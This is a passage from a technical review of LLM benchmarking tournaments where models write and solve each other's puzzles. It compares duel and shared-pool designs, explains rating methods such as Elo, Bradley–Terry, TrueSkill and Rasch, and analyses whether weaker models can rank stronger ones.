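### Adapting to an opponent

In a duel, a setter can learn from earlier rounds. The Token Games shows the setter all previous puzzles in the duel, their outcomes, and its own notes, but not the opponent's notes. The instructions suggest using the earlier puzzles and outcomes to judge difficulty. The solver sees only the current puzzle. In MathDuels, setters write all their problems before anyone answers them, so they get no such feedback.

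Puzzles become harder during a duel. Solvers failed on 16 per cent of valid puzzles in the first round and 25 per cent in the sixth, after which the rate stayed between about 22 and 26 per cent. Setters also made mistakes more often, on 22.5 per cent of puzzles in the first round and 30.3 per cent in the sixth.

This doesn't show that setters discovered the weaknesses of particular opponents. For the first version, Henniger and Poesia gave all the valid puzzles to GPT-5 mini outside the duels. It solved 87 per cent of those from the first round and 77 per cent of those from the tenth. Since the puzzles were often written for a different opponent, this suggests that they became harder in general. Duels in which the setter sees no history would show how much of the increase comes from feedback.

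Some setters seemed to barely take the contest into account. GPT-5 mini often left helpful comments in its puzzles, sometimes including the expected answer. Henniger and Poesia found no misleading comments or variable names, although the rules don't forbid them. Stronger models wrote less informative comments.

In a duel, a setter can exploit a weakness that only one opponent has, and its success would count in full towards the result. In a shared pool, the same problem would stop only one of 18 solvers and add little to the setter's rating. Duels are therefore better for measuring how one model fares against another, and pools for finding which problems are hard for models in general.

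### Different questions for different models

Solvers in a shared pool all face almost the same questions, so their results are easy to compare. In duels, every puzzle goes to a single opponent. If one model solves 90 per cent of its puzzles and another 85 per cent, the first may just have had easier puzzles. The Token Games reduces this problem by having every model meet every other equally often, but difficulty can still vary because setters react to what has happened in each duel.

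Henniger and Poesia later gave the puzzles to three other solvers (GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3.8 27B), which in effect made the puzzles a shared pool. On average, the three solved 96 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles, 54 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 23 per cent of GPT-5.4's. This supports the duel results, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely beat an opponent as setter and GPT-5.4 often did. But the averages hide differences between solvers. Qwen3.8 27B solved 35 per cent of GPT-5.4's puzzles and Grok 4 Fast only 2 per cent, so a duel against Grok 4 Fast alone would have made those puzzles look almost impossible.

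Even a shared pool does not give every model exactly the same test, because no model answers its own questions. The model that sets the hardest questions skips them, which raises its simple average. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) shows that this effect can matter outside mathematics. It tests how well models understand indirect and playful Chinese online comments, and scores each solver only on other models' questions. Questions by Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral were much harder than those by Qwen and Claude. The best solver, Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 81.42 per cent, and the exclusion probably didn't help it, because it skipped only its own relatively easy questions. MathDuels adjusts for such differences by estimating each problem's difficulty along with each solver's ability.

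### The cost of adding a model

A shared pool yields more attempts per question. The Token Games needed 12,852 puzzles to obtain 9,231 attempts, while MathDuels obtained 10,062 attempts from 559 problems. More than half of the model calls in The Token Games were used to write puzzles, thousands of which were invalid and never reached an opponent.

Both tournaments grow roughly with the square of the number of models, as long as every model meets every other. Doubling the entries in The Token Games would raise the number of duels from 918 to 3,780. One new entry would require 108 more duels and 1,512 new puzzles, half of them written by existing models. At the average price so far, that would cost about $280, but prices vary widely. GPT-5.4's part cost $401 and Grok 4 Fast's cost $1.67. Henniger and Poesia point out that a new model doesn't have to play every other model, because the rating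 formula also works when only some pairs have played.

A new entry in MathDuels would write 30 problems for the 19 existing entries to attempt, and would attempt the 559 old problems itself. That makes about 1,130 attempts but only 30 new problems, because the old ones are reused. If the old problems become public, a later model may have seen them in training, and its score would then partly reflect memory. Duels carry less of this risk because setters write new puzzles each time, although they may still borrow ideas that other models know.

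Both projects have public leaderboards and plan to add models to them. The table in the revised version of The Token Games and the MathDuels table of April 2026 have only seven models in common, so a reader can't combine the two rankings into one. The seven are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V3.2. The Token Games table also covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.7 Max and GLM-5.2. The MathDuels table also covers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.7 and Step 3.5 Flash.

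## How do wins, draws and losses become a ranking?

Most tournaments give each model a rating, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. They do this because a count of wins ranks models fairly only if they have all faced the same opponents equally often, and it doesn't show how much stronger one model is than another.

### Three models on one scale

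The **Bradley–Terry model** gives each player a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A beats B with probability a/(a + b). Suppose A beats B 7–3 and B beats C 8–2. Strengths of 28, 12 and 3 match both results exactly, because 28/(28 + 12) = 0.7 and 12/(12 + 3) = 0.8. With these strengths, A should beat C in 28 games out of 31, or about nine in ten. If A does beat C 9–1, the same strengths fit all three results almost perfectly.

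The **Elo scale** turns these strengths into ratings that people can compare by subtraction. A rating is 400 times the logarithm (to base 10) of the strength, which gives

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win half the games between them. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91 per cent. A record of w wins and l losses corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(w/l) points.

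| Pair | Record | Gap from this record alone | Gap in the joint fit | Wins expected from the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7–3 | 147 | 146 | 6.98 |
| B against C | 8–2 | 241 | 239 | 7.98 |
| A against C | 9–1 | 382 | 385 | 9.02 |

The gaps of 147 and 241 add up to 388, slightly more than the 382 from A's games against C, so no three ratings match every record exactly. A joint fit finds the ratings that make the full set of thirty results most probable. At those ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number: 16 for A, 11 for B and 3 for C. The fitted gaps are very close to the three separate gaps here, but they would be far off if C had won most of its games against A.

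The meaning of a rating gap depends on what counts as a game. In The Token Games, one game is a whole duel, and a one-point victory counts as much as a seven-point victory. GPT-5.4's rating of 1746 and GPT-5.5's of 1445 imply that GPT-5.4 should score about 85 per cent in duels between them, with a draw worth half a win. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 solves 85 per cent of the puzzles. Longer duels would probably widen the gaps, because the better model is more likely to finish ahead over more rounds. In MathDuels, one game is one attempt at one problem.

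Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so the organisers have to choose a reference point for the scale. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000 because its name comes first alphabetically, while Xu and colleagues set Grok 4.1 Fast at 1500. GPT-5.4's 1746 in the first tournament therefore can't be compared with its 2268 as a solver in the second. Game Arena, the platform on which models play chess, poker and other games, normally puts the weakest model at zero, so a weaker newcomer would raise every other rating. When the pool grew from 23 to 39 models, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead held the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*.

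### Why the weaker model must sometimes win

A 9–1 record gives a rating gap of 382 points, but a 10–0 record gives an infinite one, because the formula divides by the number of losses. With a true gap of 382 points, the stronger model would win ten games in a row about 35 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 91 per cent with a gap of 800 points and 99 per cent with 1,200. A larger gap always makes a 10–0 result more probable, so no finite gap fits it best.

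A perfect record between two models still gives finite ratings if other results connect them. Suppose A had beaten C 10–0 in the example instead of 9–1. The ratings would stay finite because C won two games against B, and B won three against A. But changing that one game out of thirty would widen the gap between A and C in the joint fit from 385 to 500 points.

The mathematician Lester Ford published the general condition in 1957. However the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If A and B both beat C 10–0, the condition fails because C has beaten no one, and C's rating falls without limit. A's 7–3 record against B still puts A 147 points above B. If two groups never play each other, the results give no information about the gap between them.

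The weakest models in a real tournament come close to violating this condition. In The Token Games, GPT-4o wrote only one puzzle that defeated an opponent, and its rating was 135. Henniger and Poesia recalculated the ratings many times from random samples of the duels, and 95 per cent of the results for GPT-4o lay between −116 and 138. The duels show that GPT-4o was weak, but not how far below the others it belongs. The gaps between strong models would also be hard to measure in a tournament with weak questions, because the models would rarely fail.

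### Draws, priors and penalties

Most fits count a draw as half a win for each side. Nine wins and a draw then become 9.5–0.5, which gives a gap of 512 points, so a single draw is enough to keep the gap finite. The Token Games and Game Arena both treat draws this way. The method loses some information, because five wins and five draws count the same as seven wins, two losses and a draw, though the first record contains no defeats. Extended versions of the formula estimate separately how often two models draw, but neither project uses them.

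When there are no draws or upsets, a fit can keep every rating finite by including a penalty that grows as ratings move away from the centre, or a prior, which is an assumption about likely ratings before any games. The penalty or prior then partly determines how far apart the ratings are.

The effect can be large. Plomecka and colleagues use a penalty in the program that decides which models play next. If two models had played only each other and one had won 10–0, the default penalty would put them about 370 points apart, and a penalty one-tenth as strong would put them 680 points apart. Game Arena's leaderboards for single games instead add a hundred-millionth of a win to each side, which would put the same two models 3,600 points apart. In practice, results against other models narrow this range. Without them, the published gap mostly reflects a technical setting, and readers can rely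 only on the order of the models.

A penalty also shrinks rating gaps that were already finite. With the scheduling program's default, a 9–1 record between two models that played only each other would give a gap of 267 points instead of 382. This does little harm in that program, which is used to determine which model is better and how certain this is, but it would distort a leaderboard that people use to see how far apart the models are.

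### Updating after every game

Chess ratings usually change after each game. The new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K controls how much one game can change the rating. A win over a much weaker opponent adds little, because the expected score was already close to 1.

The ratings from this method depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and A wins 7–3. A ends 43 points ahead if its seven wins come first, and 127 points ahead if B's three wins come first. Fitting the ratings to all ten games at once puts A 147 points ahead in either order.

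Language models whose parameters no longer change don't improve or decline as people do, so there is little reason to give their recent games more weight. Plomecka and colleagues give this as a reason to refit all of Game Arena's results together from time to time, and they treat a model with new surrounding software as a new entrant. The same reasoning applies to the duels in The Token Games, whose results Henniger and Poesia also fit together.

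**TrueSkill** also updates after each result, but it stores two numbers for each player: a mean, which is the best estimate of its skill, and an uncertainty. A common starting point is a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. The calculation assumes that a player's performance in any one game varies randomly around its skill. An update then has three steps:

1. From the two means and uncertainties, TrueSkill calculates how likely the result was.
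2. It raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was surprising. Each shift is also proportional to the square of that player's own uncertainty.
3. It reduces both uncertainties, because the game has provided some evidence.

With the settings Cao and Zhao chose for the tournament described below, and with draws ruled out, one game between two new players moves the winner's mean from 25 to about 29.1 and the loser's to about 20.9. Both uncertainties fall to about 7.2. If a new player instead beats an established player with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, the new player's mean rises by more than 5 and the established player's falls by less than 0.1. TrueSkill can also add a little uncertainty before each game to allow for changes in a player's skill.

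### What a newcomer does to the old ratings

In a joint fit, a new model can change the rating gap between two old ones even if they never play each other again. Suppose A has beaten B 7–3, and a new model D then finishes 5–5 against each of them. The results against D suggest that A and B are equally good, so the gap between them falls from 147 to 94 points. This change is reasonable if one scale describes all three models, but misleading if D has a weakness that only B can exploit.

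*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) compared how rating methods respond when a new model joins. Eleven models debated the answers to 50 exam questions in 5,500 debates, with GPT-4o as the judge. When a new model joined, DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry rating rose from 1963.0 to 1981.0, while its TrueSkill rating fell only from 492.0 to 489.4. Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill to keep established models' scores stable.

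These figures are weak evidence for TrueSkill because the two ratings are on different scales. Depending on how far apart the models are, a shift of 18 points could be trivial on one scale and a shift of 2.6 could matter on the other. A shift shared by all models would not change the ranking. TrueSkill is also stable partly because it hardly moves an established rating, even a wrong one. That suits a continuing league, where published scores should not keep changing. For a completed tournament of unchanging models, a joint fit uses the evidence better and is easy to rerun when a model joins.

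Game Arena shows that a ranking based on joint ratings can stay stable in a large pool. After 16 models joined, none of the 15 unchanged models moved by more than one place relative to the others. The ratings themselves changed more. GPT-5.5, the former leader, fell from 310.6 to 283.6, but the newcomers may not explain the whole drop, because eight of the older models had also replayed their games with updated software.

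### Rating the questions as well

The **Rasch model** uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the players. A right answer counts as a win for the solver and a wrong answer as a win for the question. The fit gives each solver an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly.

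This suits a shared pool, where solvers face slightly different questions because none answers its own. If two solvers each get eight out of ten right, the one that was given questions more of the other solvers got wrong gets the higher ability estimate. When two solvers attempt exactly the same questions, their estimates depend only on how many they get right, not on which ones. The formula also assumes that a sufficiently weak solver always fails, which is untrue when the answer can be guessed, as in the MathDuels problem whose answer was either 1 or 0.

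In MathDuels, a setter's rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems. Xu and colleagues cap the difficulty of problems with a wrong answer key at the average difficulty of the problems the setter answered correctly. If that average is 1,300, a problem of difficulty 1,900 with a wrong answer key counts as 1,300, while one of difficulty 1,000 still counts as 1,000. Such problems can therefore lower a setter's average.

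Every model solved many of the same problems, and without a penalty the estimated difficulties of those problems would fall without limit. The fit therefore includes a mild penalty that pulls each difficulty towards the average for all problems. The strength of the penalty determines how far below average these problems end up, which directly affects setters' ratings because they are averages of problem difficulties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's setting score of 1624 and Grok 4.20's of 1020 support the claim that Gemini wrote harder problems, but the 604-point gap is not an exact measurement.

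MathDuels gives equal weight to solving and setting in its overall rating, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2214 for solving and 1624 for setting average to 1919. But solving affects the final order more, because solving ratings span 1,004 points and setting ratings only 604.

An extension of the Rasch model estimates the setter's strength within the fit itself. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use it for mathematics questions in a protocol where models criticise each other's answers. They split each question's difficulty into two parts:

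difficulty of the question = strength of its setter + remainder.

If a setter has a strength of 1500 and one of its questions has a difficulty of 1650, the remainder is 150. A prior that keeps the remainders close to zero determines the split between strength and remainder. The results alone can't do this, because adding 50 to the setter's strength and subtracting 50 from all its remainders would leave every difficulty unchanged. The prior also helps when a question has few attempts, by pulling its estimated difficulty towards the usual level of its setter. The penalty in MathDuels instead pulls the estimate towards the average for all setters.

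The eight models wrote 44 questions each, and up to seven others answered each question. Marro and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to four-fifths of the questions and used it to predict the results on the rest. Its predictions were right 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for a prediction based only on how often solvers succeeded overall. The pool ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so many results were easy to predict, and a pool of closely matched models would be a harder test.

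Duels give too little information about individual puzzles for a Rasch fit. Only one solver attempts each puzzle, and it either succeeds or fails, so the puzzle's estimated difficulty would come almost entirely from the penalty. A setter's overall strength is still measurable, because many different opponents attempt its puzzles. A fit with one strength for each setter and one for each solver, but no remainders for individual puzzles, would therefore suit the individual rounds of duels.

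### Choosing who plays whom

A full round robin, in which every model plays every other equally often, includes many games between models whose order is already clear. It may also repeat games more than a ranking needs. Henniger and Poesia ran the tournament in The Token Games three times and ranked the models separately each time. The average rank correlation between the three rankings was 0.95. They conclude that one run would have been enough to recover the ranking, at a third of the cost.

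Some evaluations play fewer games by comparing every model with a single reference opponent. Two models being ranked then never meet, so an estimate of the gap between them combines the errors from two sets of games. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) found that direct comparisons in a tournament ranked models more reliably than comparisons through a reference, and that fewer of them were needed. It used a language model as the judge, but the reason for preferring direct comparisons applies equally when a program marks the answers.

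Plomecka and colleagues instead concentrate games on the pairs whose order is uncertain. Game Arena starts with a target number of games for each pair and regularly estimates the level of confidence about which model is better. The target stays the same up to 95 per cent confidence, then falls, slowly at first. A target of 100 games becomes 78 at 98 per cent confidence and 48 at 99 per cent. If later results reduce the confidence, the pair can resume play.

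They tested the method on a completed chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. The program selected which pairs of models to compare and needed only 1,462 of those games. Its ranking put 1.1 per cent of pairs in a different order from the full tournament, compared with 2.1 per cent when the same number of games was spread evenly. The selective method always found the same five best models, while the even spread did so in 54.5 per cent of runs.

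In regular use across ten games, the program scheduled 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, about 62 per cent fewer. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played nearly all the matches they were allowed, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5 per cent. In two team games, the reduction was too large because the program counted each match as four independent results, so the results appeared certain too early. The reduction in the other eight games was 61.9 per cent. Plomecka and colleagues could compare the method with a full set of real results only in chess, so the evidence for its accuracy in other games comes from simulations.

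A newcomer could play even fewer games if the existing ranking is reliable. Cao and Zhao suggest starting with an opponent in the middle of the list, then moving up after a win and down after a loss. With eleven established models, the newcomer would need to play about four opponents to find its place. But one unrepresentative result sends it into the wrong half of the list, and later games cannot correct the mistake.

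Selective pairing is most useful when games are expensive. It saved Game Arena an estimated $2.4 million, roughly a thousand times the total cost of The Token Games. When models answer questions from a shared pool, organizers can similarly select which old questions to give a new solver. A strong newcomer to MathDuels could skip many of the roughly 220 problems that every model has solved, because it would almost certainly solve them too.

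## Can weaker models rank stronger ones?

Gould and colleagues claim that weaker models can rank stronger ones, based on one experiment with six models. Nobody repeated that experiment in the larger tournaments of 2026, but those tournaments' results help show how far the claim holds. They also support a different arrangement, in which stronger models write the questions and weaker ones answer them.

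### The experiment in SKATE

Gould and colleagues began with four models they describe as weaker: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each model could set one question per round for 50 rounds, giving at most 200 questions in a game. Every model answered every question, including its own. The main scoring method compares models in pairs on each question. The model with the higher p(correct) wins, and a difference of less than 0.05 counts as a draw. TrueSkill turns these results into a ranking.

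Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 next answered the same questions without writing any. When Gould and colleagues ranked all six models, the four earlier ones kept their order and the questions separated the two Sonnets. Sonnet 3.5 then set questions for all six models, and finally Sonnet 4 did too. The ranking hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the weaker models' questions had been enough to rank the stronger ones.

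The weaker setters had no information about the Sonnets. Each saw only its own earlier questions and its scores on them, and was instructed to aim at its own level, with questions it would get right 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Any question that separated the Sonnets did so because something difficult for the setter, such as GPT-4o, was also difficult for one of the Sonnets.

Gould and colleagues also checked whether the order in which models are added affects the ranking, as it can with TrueSkill. They added Sonnet 3.5 before Sonnet 4, then repeated the process with Sonnet 4 first. The final ranking was the same both times. This is reassuring about the rating method, but it doesn't test whether weak setters write good enough questions.

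### How strong is this evidence?

With two newcomers, there was only one pair of stronger models to rank, and a random guess would be right half the time. One newcomer, Sonnet 3.5, was also barely stronger than the best setter, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the full six-player game, Sonnet 4 scored 30.7, Sonnet 3.5 scored 25.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24.7. With TrueSkill's usual settings, and ignoring draws, Sonnet 4 would win about 80 per cent of comparisons with Sonnet 3.5, which would win about 57 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

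Outside evidence doesn't clearly put Sonnet 3.5 ahead of Gemini either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gould and colleagues list Gemini at 62.3 per cent and Sonnet 3.5 at 59.9. Sonnet 3.5 did come first in all five of their smaller games against Gemini, GPT-4o and Haiku 3, and it may well be slightly better at predicting what code prints. But only Sonnet 4 was clearly stronger than all four models setting the challenges, so the experiment mostly shows that the setters could recognise one stronger model.

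The last two steps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Sonnets' questions were added to the old ones instead of replacing them. If every setter filled its quota, the weaker models wrote 200 of the 250 questions behind the third ranking and 200 of the 300 behind the last. Rankings that share most of their questions will usually agree. A stricter test would compare a ranking from the Sonnets' questions alone with one from the weaker models' questions alone.

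When the Sonnets first joined, only the other four models had some of their own questions to answer. Any advantage from answering their own questions would have lowered the Sonnets' ranking, which makes the result more convincing.

A larger test would be affordable, since all the experiments in SKATE cost less than $500 in total. Five strong new models would give ten pairs to compare, and a random guess would have a 1 in 120 chance of ordering all five correctly.

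### Questions that the setter cannot answer

The instructions set a minimum of 0.55 for the setter's own p(correct), and none of Claude Haiku 3.5's questions met it. These questions could still separate Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4, because that depends on how difficult they are for the two Sonnets. A question that Haiku 3.5 gets wrong is more likely to be difficult for a Sonnet than one that Haiku 3.5 answers easily.

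Gould and colleagues measured each model's skill at setting questions by how often the other models got them wrong, and its skill at answering by how often it got the others' questions right. Most models were about equally good at both, but Haiku 3.5 was better at setting and Sonnet 4 was slightly better at answering. If the tournament had required setters to answer their own questions correctly, it would have lost every question Haiku 3.5 wrote, possibly including some of those most useful for comparing the Sonnets.

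The same thing can happen in mathematics. In MathDuels, DeepSeek V3.2 asked how large the integral of a function that averages zero between 0 and 1 can be, relative to the function itself, with both sizes measured by a kind of root-mean-square. DeepSeek's own answer was wrong, but the problem still separated the 17 models that Xu and colleagues evaluated on it. They report that 15 found the correct value, 1/π, and two did not.

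A setter that can't answer its own question also has trouble judging why the question is hard. The program might depend on a subtle rule of Python, or it might just be long and tedious. Such questions are still usable, but their quality depends more on luck.

### Why easy questions say little about strong models

The Rasch formula is simplest in logits, units of about 174 points on the Elo scale. If a solver's ability exceeds a question's difficulty by x logits, its chance p of a right answer is

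p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small increase d in ability raises the chance of success by about p(1 − p) × d. Suppose a solver attempts n questions of equal difficulty. Its share of right answers will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the slope gives the resulting error in the estimate of its ability:

standard error = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

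Each question thus adds p(1 − p), known as its information, to the precision of the estimate. Information is highest, at 0.25, when ability equals difficulty and the solver has an even chance. When the solver is four logits above the question, its chance of success is 98.2 per cent and the information is about 0.018. A tournament would need about fourteen times as many of these questions as evenly matched ones to measure ability equally well.

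The last column of the table gives the approximate number of questions needed to tell apart two solvers whose abilities differ by one logit. Both solvers answer the same questions, and they count as told apart when the difference between them is twice its standard error. The lead in the first column is the average for the two solvers.

| Lead over the question, in logits | Lead in Elo points | Chance of success | Information per question | Questions needed |
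|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 32 |
| 1 | 174 | 73% | 0.197 | 41 |
| 2 | 347 | 88% | 0.105 | 76 |
| 3 | 521 | 95% | 0.045 | 177 |
| 4 | 695 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 453 |
| 5 | 869 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1,203 |

SKATE's four weaker setters could write at most 200 questions. By this calculation, that is enough for solvers three logits above the questions but not for solvers four logits above them. The calculation treats each question as independent evidence, but questions from one setter often resemble each other, so the number needed is probably higher.

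In practice, a setter's questions vary in difficulty, which helps weak setters considerably. If 180 questions are four logits below the solvers' level and 20 are at their level, the 180 contribute about 3.2 units of information and the 20 contribute 5. The total just reaches the 8 units required in the table, which 200 easy questions would not reach. A weak setter can therefore be useful if it occasionally writes a hard question, even by accident.

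Asking an easy question many times, as SKATE does, doesn't help much in separating strong models. Two solvers one logit apart would have p(correct) values of about 0.62 and 0.38 on a question at their own level, a clear win for the better one. On a question four logits below them, they would have values of about 0.99 and 0.97, which SKATE counts as a draw. SKATE's alternative scoring method only records whether a model's p(correct) reaches 0.55, so two strong models would draw on nearly every question that a weak model wrote.

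If every strong model gets every question right, the results show only that the models' ability is well above the questions' difficulty. A model that failed 1.5 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 200 questions without an error. A perfect score on 200 questions therefore suggests that a model's ability exceeds the questions' difficulty by at least 4.2 logits, but it sets no upper limit on the gap. Doubling the number of questions would raise the minimum by only about 0.7 logits, and the models would still be tied.

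TrueSkill treats every draw as evidence that two players are about equally good, so it moves their mean ratings closer together and reduces the uncertainty in both. If two strong models drew 200 times because the weaker models' questions were too easy for both, the leaderboard would show them as equal with low uncertainty, even if one was better. The results would still show that both were stronger than the models that set the questions.

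### Weak setters in The Token Games

In The Token Games, weak models almost never win the rounds in which they set the puzzle. Claude Haiku 4.5 won 1.8 per cent of its rounds as setter, Qwen3-Coder 0.6 per cent and GPT-4o 0.1 per cent. Henniger and Poesia found that Haiku 4.5's puzzles were usually too easy, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder usually got their own solutions wrong.

These results don't directly contradict SKATE, because models must supply a working solution to each puzzle they set, which makes it hard for a weak model to set one beyond its own ability. The win rates also combine results against strong and weak opponents, and don't show whether the puzzles would rank two strong solvers correctly.

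The three solvers that attempted the puzzles after the duels provide a more direct test. The table gives the share of each setter's valid puzzles they solved, based on counts in Henniger and Poesia.

| Setter | Valid puzzles | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3.8 27B | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 180 | 98% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 691 | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 679 | 89% | 87% | 66% |
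| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 639 | 67% | 72% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 670 | 33% | 35% | 2% |

GPT-4o was by far the weakest solver in the tournament, solving only 21 per cent of its opponents' valid puzzles. All three solvers in the table are much better than that, yet GPT-4o's 180 puzzles clearly separate two of them. Grok 4 Fast failed on 19 and Qwen3.8 27B on only 2. Haiku 4.5's puzzles give the same order, with 56 failures for Grok and 16 for Qwen. Some of Grok's failures may have been errors in formatting rather than reasoning, but it also did worst of the three on harder puzzles. These results probably support SKATE's claim better than SKATE's own experiment does, because the gap in ability between setter and solvers is much larger.

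The weak setters could not separate GPT-5.4 Nano from Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen solved one more of GPT-4o's puzzles than Nano did, while Nano had five fewer failures on Haiku 4.5's. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Stronger setters also gave conflicting results, with Qwen doing better on Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzles and Nano on GPT-5.5's. The two models may have different strengths, in which case no single order would be correct.

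The table also fits the calculation about information. Qwen leads Grok by 6 to 9 percentage points on puzzles from the two weak setters, 21 on Claude Opus 4.7's and 50 on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The lead shrinks to 33 points on GPT-5.4's puzzles, which are so hard that Grok solves almost none.

Even a mixed group of setters produced few puzzles that the best solvers failed. GPT-5.4 failed 5 of the 455 valid puzzles it faced, and GPT-5.5 failed 12 of 494. The difference in their failure rates is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be chance. GPT-5.5 also faced GPT-5.4's puzzles, which were the hardest in the tournament, and GPT-5.4 did not. Nearly a thousand attempts, many at puzzles by other leading models, did not show which of the two is the better solver.

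### Newcomers in MathDuels

MathDuels provides evidence about how much a stronger setter adds. Xu and colleagues treated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as newcomers and tested their problems against the three most accurate solvers among the other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5). At least one of the three failed to solve 27.6 per cent of the newcomers' problems, compared with 8.0 per cent of the problems set by the other 17 entries.

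Xu and colleagues state that the newcomers wrote 275 problems, but this can't be right, because every entry wrote 30. The percentages fit 16 problems out of 58 for the newcomers and 40 out of 501 for the rest, and these totals add up to the tournament's 559 valid problems. With only 58 problems, the newcomers' true rate could plausibly be from about 18 to 40 per cent. Even 18 per cent is more than twice the rate for the others.

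The comparison slightly favours the newcomers. All three earlier leaders faced the newcomers' problems, but only two of them faced a problem set by the third. This affects about 90 of the 501 problems, so it can explain only a small part of the difference.

If the counts are right, 40 of the 56 problems that an earlier leader failed to solve still came from entries other than the newcomers. Each newcomer produced about eight such problems, and each of the 17 other entries produced about two. A large group of less capable setters can therefore make up for a low success rate by writing more problems. However, the 17 were not all weak, since they included GPT-5.2, the third-best setter in the tournament. The counts also include problems that all three leaders failed to solve, which don't help rank them.

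A setter's solving skill is also an imperfect guide to how useful its problems are. Grok 4.20 was a fairly good solver, but the average difficulty of its problems was 1,248 Elo points below GPT-5.4's solving ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems were 644 points below it on average. By the formula above, a problem of Gemini's average difficulty gives about 30 times as much information about GPT-5.4 as one of Grok's. The exact ratio is unreliable because the fit's penalty affects the estimated difficulty of very easy problems, but the difference is large.

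### Weak solvers ranking strong setters

Weaker models can also help rank stronger ones by trying to solve their puzzles. If a solver solves 70 per cent of one setter's puzzles and 40 per cent of another's, the second setter probably writes harder puzzles. The solver doesn't have to be as capable as either setter, because a program checks its answers.

In The Token Games, three solvers that were clearly weaker than the leading setters reproduced the order of difficulty of the 18 setters' puzzles almost exactly. Henniger and Poesia compared how often each solver failed on a setter's valid puzzles with how often that setter's opponents had failed in the duels. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.98 for the individual solvers, and 0.99 for their average.

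This agreement is about the difficulty of valid puzzles, not the final ranking of the models. In the published tables, the rank correlation between the three solvers' average failure rate and the duel ratings is only about 0.62, mainly because the duels penalise setters for wrong solutions, while the later test left those puzzles out. GPT-5.5 at low effort wrote the fourth-hardest valid puzzles for the three solvers but came fourteenth in the duels because two-thirds of its puzzles were invalid.

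Weak solvers, like weak setters, provide limited information, in their case because the questions are too hard for them. Grok 4 Fast solved 21 per cent of GPT-5.5's puzzles, 22 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 24 per cent of those that GPT-5.5 wrote at low effort, so its results barely distinguish the three setters. GPT-5.4 Nano, a stronger solver, solved 44, 67 and 87 per cent of the same three sets. Using several solvers of different strengths makes it more likely that at least one solver's results will distinguish any given pair of setters.

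### When each method works

Weak setters can rank strong solvers when a program supplies the right answers, because they can then ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Some of the questions must also be hard enough to make a strong solver fail. To judge whether the questions can separate two solvers, count those that exactly one of them gets right. If there are only ten, two equally good solvers would split them 8–2 or more unevenly about 11 per cent of the time, but 9–1 or more unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time.

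When such questions are rare, writing more of the same kind will help slowly, if at all. The setters need a way to write harder ones, perhaps by revising their questions as in MathDuels. Weak setters are most useful when the solvers differ widely, as Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4 Fast did, and least useful for choosing between top models of similar strength.

Weak solvers can rank strong setters when they solve some but not all of each setter's challenges, and when the challenges contain no hidden random secrets. The ranking measures how well models write hard challenges. In The Token Games, this ability correlated with solving challenges but was not the same skill.

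As setters improve, a tournament will have to replace solvers such as Grok 4 Fast, whose results could hardly have distinguished GPT-5.4 from a setter with even harder puzzles.

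## Which errors make a ranking look more certain than it is?

A rating usually comes with an error margin, such as TrueSkill's uncertainty or a 95 per cent interval, which covers only the sources of error that the calculation allows for. If the calculation counts one piece of evidence several times, or ignores a bias that affects every question, the margin is too narrow, and collecting more results of the same kind narrows it further.

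### Noise in a single score

SKATE estimates p(correct) from repeated attempts, so every score has some random error. It repeats each question until the estimated standard error falls below 0.05, which takes about 100 attempts for a model that is right half the time and about 20 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. If two models' scores then differ by at least 0.05, the model with the higher score wins the question.

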